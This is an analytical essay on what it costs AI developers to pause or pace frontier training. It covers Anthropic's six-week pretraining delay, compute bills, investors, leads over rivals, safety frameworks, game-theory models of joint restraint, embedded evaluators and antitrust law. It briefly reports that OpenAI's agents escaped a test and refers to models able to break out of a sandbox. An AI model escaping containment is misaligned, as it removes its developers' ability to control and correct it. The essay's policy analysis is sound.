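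Anthropic might not break even if its revenue stalled for several years. It expects to pay $451.6 billion for committed computing by the end of 2030. After the first year, that leaves about $381 billion over 39 months, or $117 billion a year. Ashika, an Indian brokerage cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*, estimates that Anthropic needs $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue for each dollar of committed computing to break even. That would require $141 billion to $147 billion a year, roughly double its third-quarter pace, though this is much less growth than Anthropic achieved in 2026. Revenue per dollar of computing also fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, as new capacity arrived.

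OpenAI's position is harder to judge because its filing for a stock market listing is confidential and the public figures come from executives and the press. CNA describes OpenAI's Stargate project as a $500 billion plan whose cost OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while press reports the following February gave a target of about $600 billion by 2030. According to earlier press reports, OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion of cash through 2029. If those reports were roughly right, OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on investors continuing to supply money, and a long slowdown would be riskier for it. None of the figures shows how much OpenAI would owe if it used less capacity than planned.

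### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, six weeks of the SpaceX contracts come to

$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ 52 × 6 ≈ $4.3 billion.

Anthropic probably paid somewhat less than $4.3 billion for those six weeks, because SpaceX was still delivering capacity and charged different fees while it did so. Anthropic could not have avoided the bill by cancelling, because the initial periods had not ended. It would have paid the same amount if pretraining had begun on time, so the bill was not a cost of the delay.

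The chips don't have to sit idle either. Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing as one shared resource and that customers want more than it can supply. Less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. When it runs short, it buys extra capacity for short periods at higher prices, and it blamed these purchases for much of the decline in its third-quarter operating result. Chips that are not training a model can therefore serve customers, replace some of those purchases, or run safety experiments. The training run will still need its chips in the new year, so part of this benefit will be lost then. The benefit is greatest if chips are scarcer in November than in spring, which seems likely given how much new capacity Anthropic expects in 2027.

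The main cost is that the new model will start earning money later. Suppose it would add a fifth to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and that the company keeps 66 cents of each extra dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, as it did in the first half of the year. The model would then earn about $0.75 billion a month after those costs. Suppose also that a successor replaces it on a fixed date, six months after the model's original release date, and that customers who account for 5 per cent of revenue tire of waiting and move to a rival for a year. All of these assumptions are guesses to illustrate the calculation.

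| Billions of dollars | Pretraining starts in November | Pretraining starts in January | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of SpaceX fees | −4.3 | −4.3 | 0 |
| Extra income from the new model | +4.5 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Income lost with departing customers | 0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| **Total** | **+0.2** | **−3.0** | **−3.2** |

The largest expense in the table, the SpaceX fee, makes no difference to the decision. The delay would cost about $1 billion if customers wait and about $3 billion if some leave. The $3 billion estimate could be too high, because a company with more demand than it can serve may quickly replace the customers who leave. It could also be too low, because if the successor and the model after it are also six weeks late, Anthropic loses the $1 billion again with each generation.

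Acting on safety can also mean giving up other research. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the commenter RogerDearnaley observed that, in addition to the pause, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Those researchers would otherwise have been improving future models, and the value of that work isn't recorded in any contract.

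Holding back a finished model probably costs more per week than delaying a training run, because the finished model could start earning money immediately. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its revenue for the first half of that year was still 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Nobody knows how much faster revenue would have grown with Mythos on sale, but a delay of a few months seems unlikely to ruin a company growing that fast.

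### Customers' reactions to pacing

Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down had unsettled some of the startups that buy from them. A startup may design a product around abilities it expects next year's model to have. If the developer slows down, that product might not work well enough to sell.

Despite any worries, Anthropic's customers were spending far more in the period up to September 2026 than before. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, meaning that a group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, even after counting those who left. That figure is limited evidence of how customers respond to pacing, because Amodei published his first essay on it only in mid-September.

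Customers have also seen hardly any slowdown yet. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that essay, and two more models on 9 November. A delay in pretraining affects customers only months later, when a model they expected doesn't come out. Most customers who would leave over the delay have no reason to do so before then.

### Investors and the decision to go public

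In September 2026 Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public then. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, interpreted this as postponing the listing to at least 2027. Altman also said in that period that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, so he may have wanted to avoid explaining a slowdown to public shareholders every quarter. But he might equally have worried about the share price, since many investors suspected that AI stocks were a bubble. A private company still has investors, though fewer of them, and they cannot sell as easily.

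Before Anthropic went public, its October filing disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Investors then bought about $81 billion of stock. Their purchases are better evidence of their attitude to the delay than later changes in the share price, because they committed money after seeing the warning. The purchases show that investors would accept a short delay at some price, but not whether they would have paid more without one. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, below the $2 trillion discussed earlier in the year, but Business Today attributes the difference to doubts about AI spending in general.

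Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought in September that investors need not mind the calls for a slowdown. He said they would mind if the companies really intended to stop training models and buying computing power, but he didn't believe they did. If he is right, investors are calm partly because they expect pacing to remain mild, and they might react very differently to a longer pause. AI stocks around the world fell on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, when investors could still imagine the whole industry slowing.

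### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The rise probably does not show that investors reward safety. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, it is worth about $220 billion, and starting one training run six weeks late seems unlikely to make the company that much more valuable.

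Index funds, which hold whatever shares are on a published list, had a separate reason to buy that day. MSCI, which compiles some of the most widely used lists, was adding Anthropic after the market closed. The shares had already gained about 11 per cent on the previous trading day. *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported at 13:53 UTC on 30 November that they were up by more than 3 per cent again before the market opened. The first version of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) is timed at 14:07. Some of the rise therefore came before at least one major outlet had reported the essay, although traders may have seen it earlier.

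Nobody has published a figure for how much MSCI funds bought. When Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq 100 index later in December, JPMorgan expected funds to need about $12.7 billion of its stock, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). That is roughly an eighth of the shares sold in the November offering, valued at the price on 30 November. Purchases on this scale can push a price up when few shares are available to trade, but SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the same index in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

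The price was also too erratic for one day's change to show much. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 19 November, and they opened at $111.50, fell as low as $73.85 within a week, and closed at $121.04 on 3 December. The $3 billion loss in the worked example is about 0.2 per cent of $1.4 trillion, which is too small to detect in a stock that often moved by 10 per cent in a day. And the essay was only partly news, because the October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

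Tech Trenches, which is scathing about Anthropic's motives, concedes that index buying makes it impossible to know how much of the rise the essay caused, but adds that the market did not treat the six-week delay as a cost. That goes slightly too far, because investors may have expected the delay to cost a few billion dollars and bought the shares for other reasons. The day's rise does make it unlikely that they saw the announcement as a disaster, since a collapse in confidence would probably have outweighed the index funds' buying.

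Anthropic's founders control the vote, so shareholders who dislike a pause can do little except sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new shares. Anthropic has well over $100 billion in the bank, so it doesn't need to do that soon. But it plans to pay for its commitments partly by raising more money, so investors will have the most influence over its pace later in the decade, when its annual bills pass $100 billion.

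## How much delay a lead over rivals allows

Rivals can punish a delay much sooner than shareholders can. A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety work and stay ahead, but leads are short. American developers seem to be a few months apart, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six months to a year. A six-week delay would therefore use up only part of a leading American developer's lead over either group, while a delay of more than a year would exceed both leads. Developers often argue that if they slowed down alone, they would lose their place without making anyone safer. That argument is weak for short delays, because developers have caught up after falling behind before, and a company can influence the others without being first.

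### What a lead measures

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach a developer's present capability. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first reached the capability its rival has today. If a rival matches in September what the leader could first do in March, the backward-looking gap is six months. But the rival might reach the leader's September level in only four months if it has just bought a lot of chips, or in ten if it can't get any. A developer planning a delay needs to know the forward-looking gap, but most published figures measure the backward-looking one because it requires no forecast. Even that figure fluctuates, since each developer releases models only every few weeks or months.

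The size of a lead also depends on which models are compared. A lead in public models matters most for sales. A lead in unreleased models matters more for safety, because a company can use those models to build their successors, and because they can escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. For example, Anthropic had Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in February 2026 but did not release it generally until June. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. On that skill, the Chinese developer was about four months behind Anthropic measured from Mythos's general release, or eight months measured from when Anthropic first had the model.

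China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A lead in revenue doesn't convert neatly into months of lead time, but it pays for the chips used to build later models. It can also outlast a lead in capability. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly while the company withheld Mythos.

### Estimates of the leads

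Amodei wrote that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, he also wrote that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. He gave no method for this second estimate, but independent estimates are close to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months. Epoch dates each model by its public release, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Adding two months for this difference would bring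 Epoch's average to about nine.

Outsiders know much less about the gaps between American developers, because a company may not have shown anyone else its best model. Comparing Anthropic's Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives a rough estimate of one gap. In June, Epoch AI noted sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on par with the preview version of Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.5, so it matched those results within about four months of Anthropic having Mythos. That fits Amodei's "few months", though the gap may have been larger or smaller on other skills.

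The lead over China would be about twice as long if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. ChinaTalk calls this learning "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which the institute estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, though it has little evidence to go on.

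These numbers also suggest that American developers could give up a lot of computing power without losing much of their lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each is worth the same, a doubling is worth

13 months ÷ 4 ≈ 3.25 months.

Halving American computing power would therefore set the United States back by about three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated a larger effect in November 2025, equating a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years.

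The present US lead over China is much shorter than the one Amodei used to hope for. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In February 2025 Amodei wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead through export controls and use part of it for safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. By September 2026 he was warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and without one any lead can seem too small to use for safety.

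### A six-week delay with a three-month lead

Suppose a developer is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by six weeks. If we count progress in weeks of ordinary work,

lead left = 13 + leader's progress during the delay − rival's progress during the delay.

The table applies this to four invented cases.

| During the six weeks | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead left |
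|---|---|---|---|
| The leader stops and the rival carries on | 0 | 6 | 7 weeks |
| The leader keeps half its usual pace | 3 | 6 | 10 weeks |
| The leader stops, and the rival slows because it has less to copy | 0 | 4 | 9 weeks |
| The leader stops, and the rival speeds up by half | 0 | 9 | 4 weeks |

The leader stays ahead in every case. But if it stops completely while the rival continues, a second six-week delay would leave it only one week ahead, and a third would put it five weeks behind. Overestimating the lead can do as much damage. If the rival had a better, unreleased model and was only four weeks behind, the first delay would put the leader two weeks behind.

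Anthropic probably kept making progress during its delay. It postponed pretraining but still released two models on 9 November. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 7 per cent by late 2026. The share for later stages of training rose from about 5 to 55 per cent. A stage's share of computing power doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress, and a new pretrained model may bring gains that more work on an old one cannot. Still, six weeks without pretraining probably shortened Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks.

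### The argument against slowing alone

A developer that slows alone may lose ground commercially, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Developers also say that slowing alone would be bad for safety. Their argument has three premises:

1. If one developer slows down, its rivals will not.
2. The developer will lose its place and be unable to regain it.
3. A developer has to be in front to influence how others build AI.

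If all three are true, a developer that slows down gives up its influence, and somebody else releases the same models slightly later. The argument also assumes that the developer is more careful than whoever would replace it, which every developer can believe about itself but can't be true of them all.

### Whether rivals follow

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to restrain this practice.

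These releases show that Google did not slow down, but they are weak evidence of how it responds when a rival slows down. Google had presumably trained most of these models before Anthropic disclosed its delay in late October, and Amodei did not publicise the delay until 30 November. Google's decisions about the models it trains in 2027 will be better evidence.

Rivals do copy measures that require less sacrifice. OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. It asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the statement has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A company would give up much less by making this commitment than by delaying for six weeks.

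If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk argues that they would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' developers might barely change. Chinese developers do seem to learn a great deal from American models. In September, Anthropic's reports attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a single campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. But the argument is much weaker if only one company delays, because Chinese developers could turn to OpenAI's and Google's models if Anthropic withheld its own. Anthropic also says that, on early evidence, hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data collected by developers who train on its models' outputs by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, those developers will lose less when a model is withheld.

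### Whether a developer can regain its place

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best available test of how much a developer loses by delaying a release. In April 2026 the company revealed that the model had found and exploited flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Anthropic made the model generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Amodei later wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

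That estimate comes from an interested party, and Amodei did not say how many months Anthropic lost. The loss was mainly in public models, because Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos from 24 February. Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the decisions Amodei lists as sacrifices, including this one, hurt Anthropic, but he thinks other considerations left it no choice in several cases. The AI critic Gary Marcus is harsher, complaining in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic simply added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay.

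Whatever Anthropic lost, it was soon competitive again, and by September Karpf considered it ahead. One recovery doesn't prove that every company could do the same, and Anthropic had unusual advantages. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A delay of a few weeks doesn't remove that advantage, because the company keeps its chips. A smaller developer might struggle to catch up.

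Catching up could also become harder if AI does more of the research, because the company with the best model would improve fastest. Tech Trenches reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. METR also found that roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If that continues, a developer that loses first place for a month could be further behind the next month. So the second premise looks wrong about 2026 but may become true later.

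### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies staying in front with what Amodei calls the "race to the top". The company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to adopt it. In recruitment, for example, when candidates accept a job because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

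After the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled that remark better. In his November essay, he writes more cautiously that the race to the top works less powerfully for a company that isn't leading, but still works to some extent, so by his own account the third premise is too strong.

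Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) objects on this ground in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that its rivals respond by joining both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate and because the company could set an example from second place or joint first. He likes the recruitment story but worries slightly that candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

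Amodei and Mowshowitz mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about how good safety practice can get. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small. If so, spreading good practice through the industry could be worth some months of acceleration. If Mowshowitz is right that the problems require much more than careful work, rivals will adopt safeguards that aren't enough, and the race will leave everyone less time to find better ones.

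The history of safety frameworks supports Mowshowitz on one point, that an organization can influence AI developers' safety practices without being in the lead. METR, which has never built a frontier model, formulated the idea of these frameworks in early 2023 with help from outside advisers. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, said in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that up to 20 companies later signed commitments to write one. Anthropic was not the leading developer in 2023, but its early adoption probably helped, since other developers could see that a competitor had accepted the idea.

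### How safety frameworks came to depend on rivals

According to Painter, a safety framework should be able to halt development. If a model is about to reach a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the required safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops advancing capabilities until the safeguards are in place. Anthropic made such a promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

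A framework like this works less well when a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous capability. METR's original proposal had an escape clause for this situation, which let a developer continue if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerable and that its own inaction would make things worse. The developer would have to notify the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Painter says that companies asked about such cases more often after the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how close its models were to American ones.

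The clause on careless rivals that OpenAI added in April 2025 also has conditions. OpenAI says that before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a right to match the least careful competitor, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them.

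Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced much of the old text with roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports, and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2023, whether Anthropic had to stop depended on its own models and safeguards, but now it also depends on its lead. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

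The new policy took effect the day Anthropic made Mythos available to its staff. In a forum discussion started by joanv, one commenter asked whether the company had timed the two together and how it could have assessed the model's alignment within about 24 hours. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that the dates were connected, but the coincidence shows why outsiders find it hard to trust a company that changes its rules while it has a new model they haven't seen.

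### What a conditional promise is worth

A promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. If the promise lapses when a rival gets close or behaves badly, the company is released from it just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint in June, calling an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept".

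A promise that depends on every rival can be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that each developer has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk model without proper safeguards, and that these chances are independent. A developer with four rivals then has a chance of

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

that at least one of them will give it grounds to relax its own rules. With nine rivals, the chance is 61 per cent. The more companies reach the frontier, the more each one's safeguards depend on the least careful of them.

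Conditional promises still have some value. Painter has seen frameworks lead companies to hire and spend more on security, because managers realise that a missing safeguard could one day hold up the next model. This benefit comes years before anyone has to pause. But managers have less reason to prepare if they think a competitor's next release will cancel the requirement.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed version 3.0 among nine complaints about Anthropic, saying that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. His defence is reasonable for some risks. If a rival has already released a model that can help a terrorist make a weapon, the terrorist can use that model, so Anthropic protects fewer people by withholding its own. The defence is much weaker for models that might escape their developer's control, because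 a second company whose agents can break out of a sandbox adds a second source of danger, even if the first company was careless.

Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, with several rivals close behind, because its alignment and security did not yet meet the standard it wanted. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. This is close to what the 2023 promise would have required, so a company can evidently show restraint without a binding promise. But nobody could hold Anthropic to the delay if its leaders changed their minds, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It could make version 3.0 firmer without giving up much by stating how many months count as a significant lead. It could also publish its estimate before relying on the exception, so that rivals and evaluators could dispute the number.

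## Slowing down together

A developer gives up less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. Rivals can keep to an agreement that nobody enforces if they expect the race to go on for a while, can catch each other cheating, and fear the danger enough. American competition law lets them cooperate on a lot of safety work, but agreeing to develop AI more slowly would be legally risky without government approval. None of the proposals made in 2026 has yet led two rivals to commit to a common pace.

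### When restraint can last

Suppose two developers each choose, every quarter, whether to hold back or race. One developer's payoff for the quarter is

- T (temptation) if it races while its rival holds back
- R (reward) if both hold back
- P (punishment) if both race
- S (the sucker's payoff) if it holds back while its rival races.

This is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. If the developers play only once, they race and get P each, although both would prefer R.

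Repeated play gives each developer a way to punish the other. Say that both hold back until somebody races, and then race forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Let w be the weight a developer puts on next quarter compared with this one, so that w = 0.9 makes $1 next quarter worth 90 cents today. If both hold back forever, each gets

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

A developer that breaks the agreement gets T once and P in every later quarter:

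T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP / (1 − w).

Holding back is at least as good if R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating in the first quarter. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later quarter. With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 2, the weight must be at least (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or one third. At exactly one third, holding back and cheating are both worth 6. A bigger prize for getting ahead makes restraint harder to sustain, so if T were 12, the weight would have to be at least 0.8.

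Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing forever is also stable. In 2011 the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published an experiment in which students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a fixed chance of another round after each one. In one version, with T = 50, R = 40 and P = 25, the formula gives a threshold of 0.4. Cooperation was still uncommon when the chance of another round was 0.5, but at 0.75 it became common as players gained experience. The students played anonymously for small sums, so chief executives who can talk to each other might do better, but an agreement that barely meets the condition looks fragile.

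### If the race may end soon

The weight w depends on how much a company values later profits and how likely a next round is. Suppose a developer values next quarter's profits at 95 per cent of this quarter's if the race is still on. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, w is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, well above one third. If the chance is only 30 per cent, w is about 0.29, and restraint fails. The race might end because one company gets too far ahead to catch, or because a government takes over. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agreement can collapse. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both developers race in it. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

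In practice, a round lasts as long as cheating goes undetected. Suppose the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, and ignore any other reason to discount the future. If rivals detect cheating within a month, w is 0.9. If detection takes six months, w falls to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and if it takes a year, w falls to about 0.28. The same two companies could therefore sustain restraint with monthly checks but not with annual ones.

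The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. In an August comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argued that the work had become so dangerous that each company had reason to stop whether or not the others did, and that one company's stopping would make it easier for others to follow. In terms of the payoffs, he puts R above T and S above P. Mowshowitz did not quite agree, but said he was much less confident about this than he had been two weeks earlier. The simple game cannot settle their disagreement, because it takes the payoffs as given and doesn't include the danger separately.

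### Profit-seeking firms that fear a disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the danger of catastrophe to a model of two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety benchmark, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing.

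There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the benchmark. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both firms' profits forever. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, may rise as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain too capable until safety catches up. Firms that want to avoid all risk have to pace themselves, which here means developing at speed g and staying level with the benchmark.

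A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms slow down from racing to pacing, each gives up (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but escapes (1 − g)β of damage from its rival's. Joint pacing is therefore worth it for both if the hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival. Racing stops being a stable outcome only if the hazard exceeds

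(1 − g)α.

As an invented example, suppose that a year of racing doubles a firm's own profits and cuts its rival's by 45 per cent (α ≈ 0.7 and β ≈ 0.6). Suppose also that safety advances at half the speed of racing and that the hazard is constant above the benchmark.

| Annual risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Race |
| About 5% to 30% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects from the other |
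| Above about 30% | Pace, unless safety is already too far behind |

These firms would accept an annual risk of 4 per cent because they count only their own lost profits. They would pace themselves at lower risks if they also cared about harm to everyone else. If safety research sped up to 80 per cent of racing speed, the cutoffs would also fall, to about 2 and 13 per cent, because a firm would gain less by racing.

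In the middle range, both firms are better off pacing, and the threat of racing forever after any breach can keep them pacing. But neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. It would slow down if it expected the rival to follow. Starting early also matters, because if the frontier is already far above the benchmark, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety that it prefers to keep racing.

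Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model that firms agree on how dangerous AI is, but real developers disagree. If one company puts the annual risk at 2 per cent and another at 20, the first may race whatever the second offers. They also treat the speed of safety research as fixed. A real developer can increase it by moving engineers to safety, so a pause might do more good than the model implies.

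### Hidden progress and embedded evaluators

Developers can use a new model internally for months before rivals learn how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by hiding each firm's progress from its rival for a fixed time L. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle range of risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough.

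With the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, pacing fails if the delay is longer than about four months at an annual disaster risk of 6 per cent, 11 months at 8 per cent, or nearly three years at 14 per cent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms are only just frightened enough to cooperate. A four-month delay is realistic, since Anthropic used Mythos internally for about that long before its general release.

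Evaluators embedded in AI developers could shorten delays. Under the plan Amodei proposed in September, a team from an organisation such as METR would check that a developer keeps its safety commitments. The team would also report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He compares this to the way bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

An evaluator who discovers a secret training run must be free to tell someone who can respond. If a confidentiality agreement forbids that, rivals learn nothing from the discovery. One organisation could work inside several developers and, without passing on technical secrets, confirm that each was keeping to the agreed pace. It would also have to be willing to report a company that pays its fees or controls its access. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's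 policy framework of June 2026 would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer. It would also introduce a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

Information has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses its safety level, s, only once. This is the probability that the team's AI is safe if it wins. Being careful slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins.

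Suppose there are two teams and both know that one leads by d. Let e measure their enmity, from 0 if a team is just as happy for its rival to succeed to 1 if it thinks that would be as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses

s = d / e,

or full safety if d is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the other team would prefer to overtake it by taking more risk. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that to 40 per cent.

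Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Information helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can respond to what they see, but these teams choose only once and can't adjust afterwards. Evaluators might therefore do best to report promptly whether a company is keeping its promises while revealing little about how close it is to its rivals.

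### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing agreement could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A good motive might not make it legal. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only then at its purpose. He thinks developers have made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect.

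A company can decide by itself to slow down, and a rival that sees this can do the same. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. But they take a legal risk if they promise each other to slow down.

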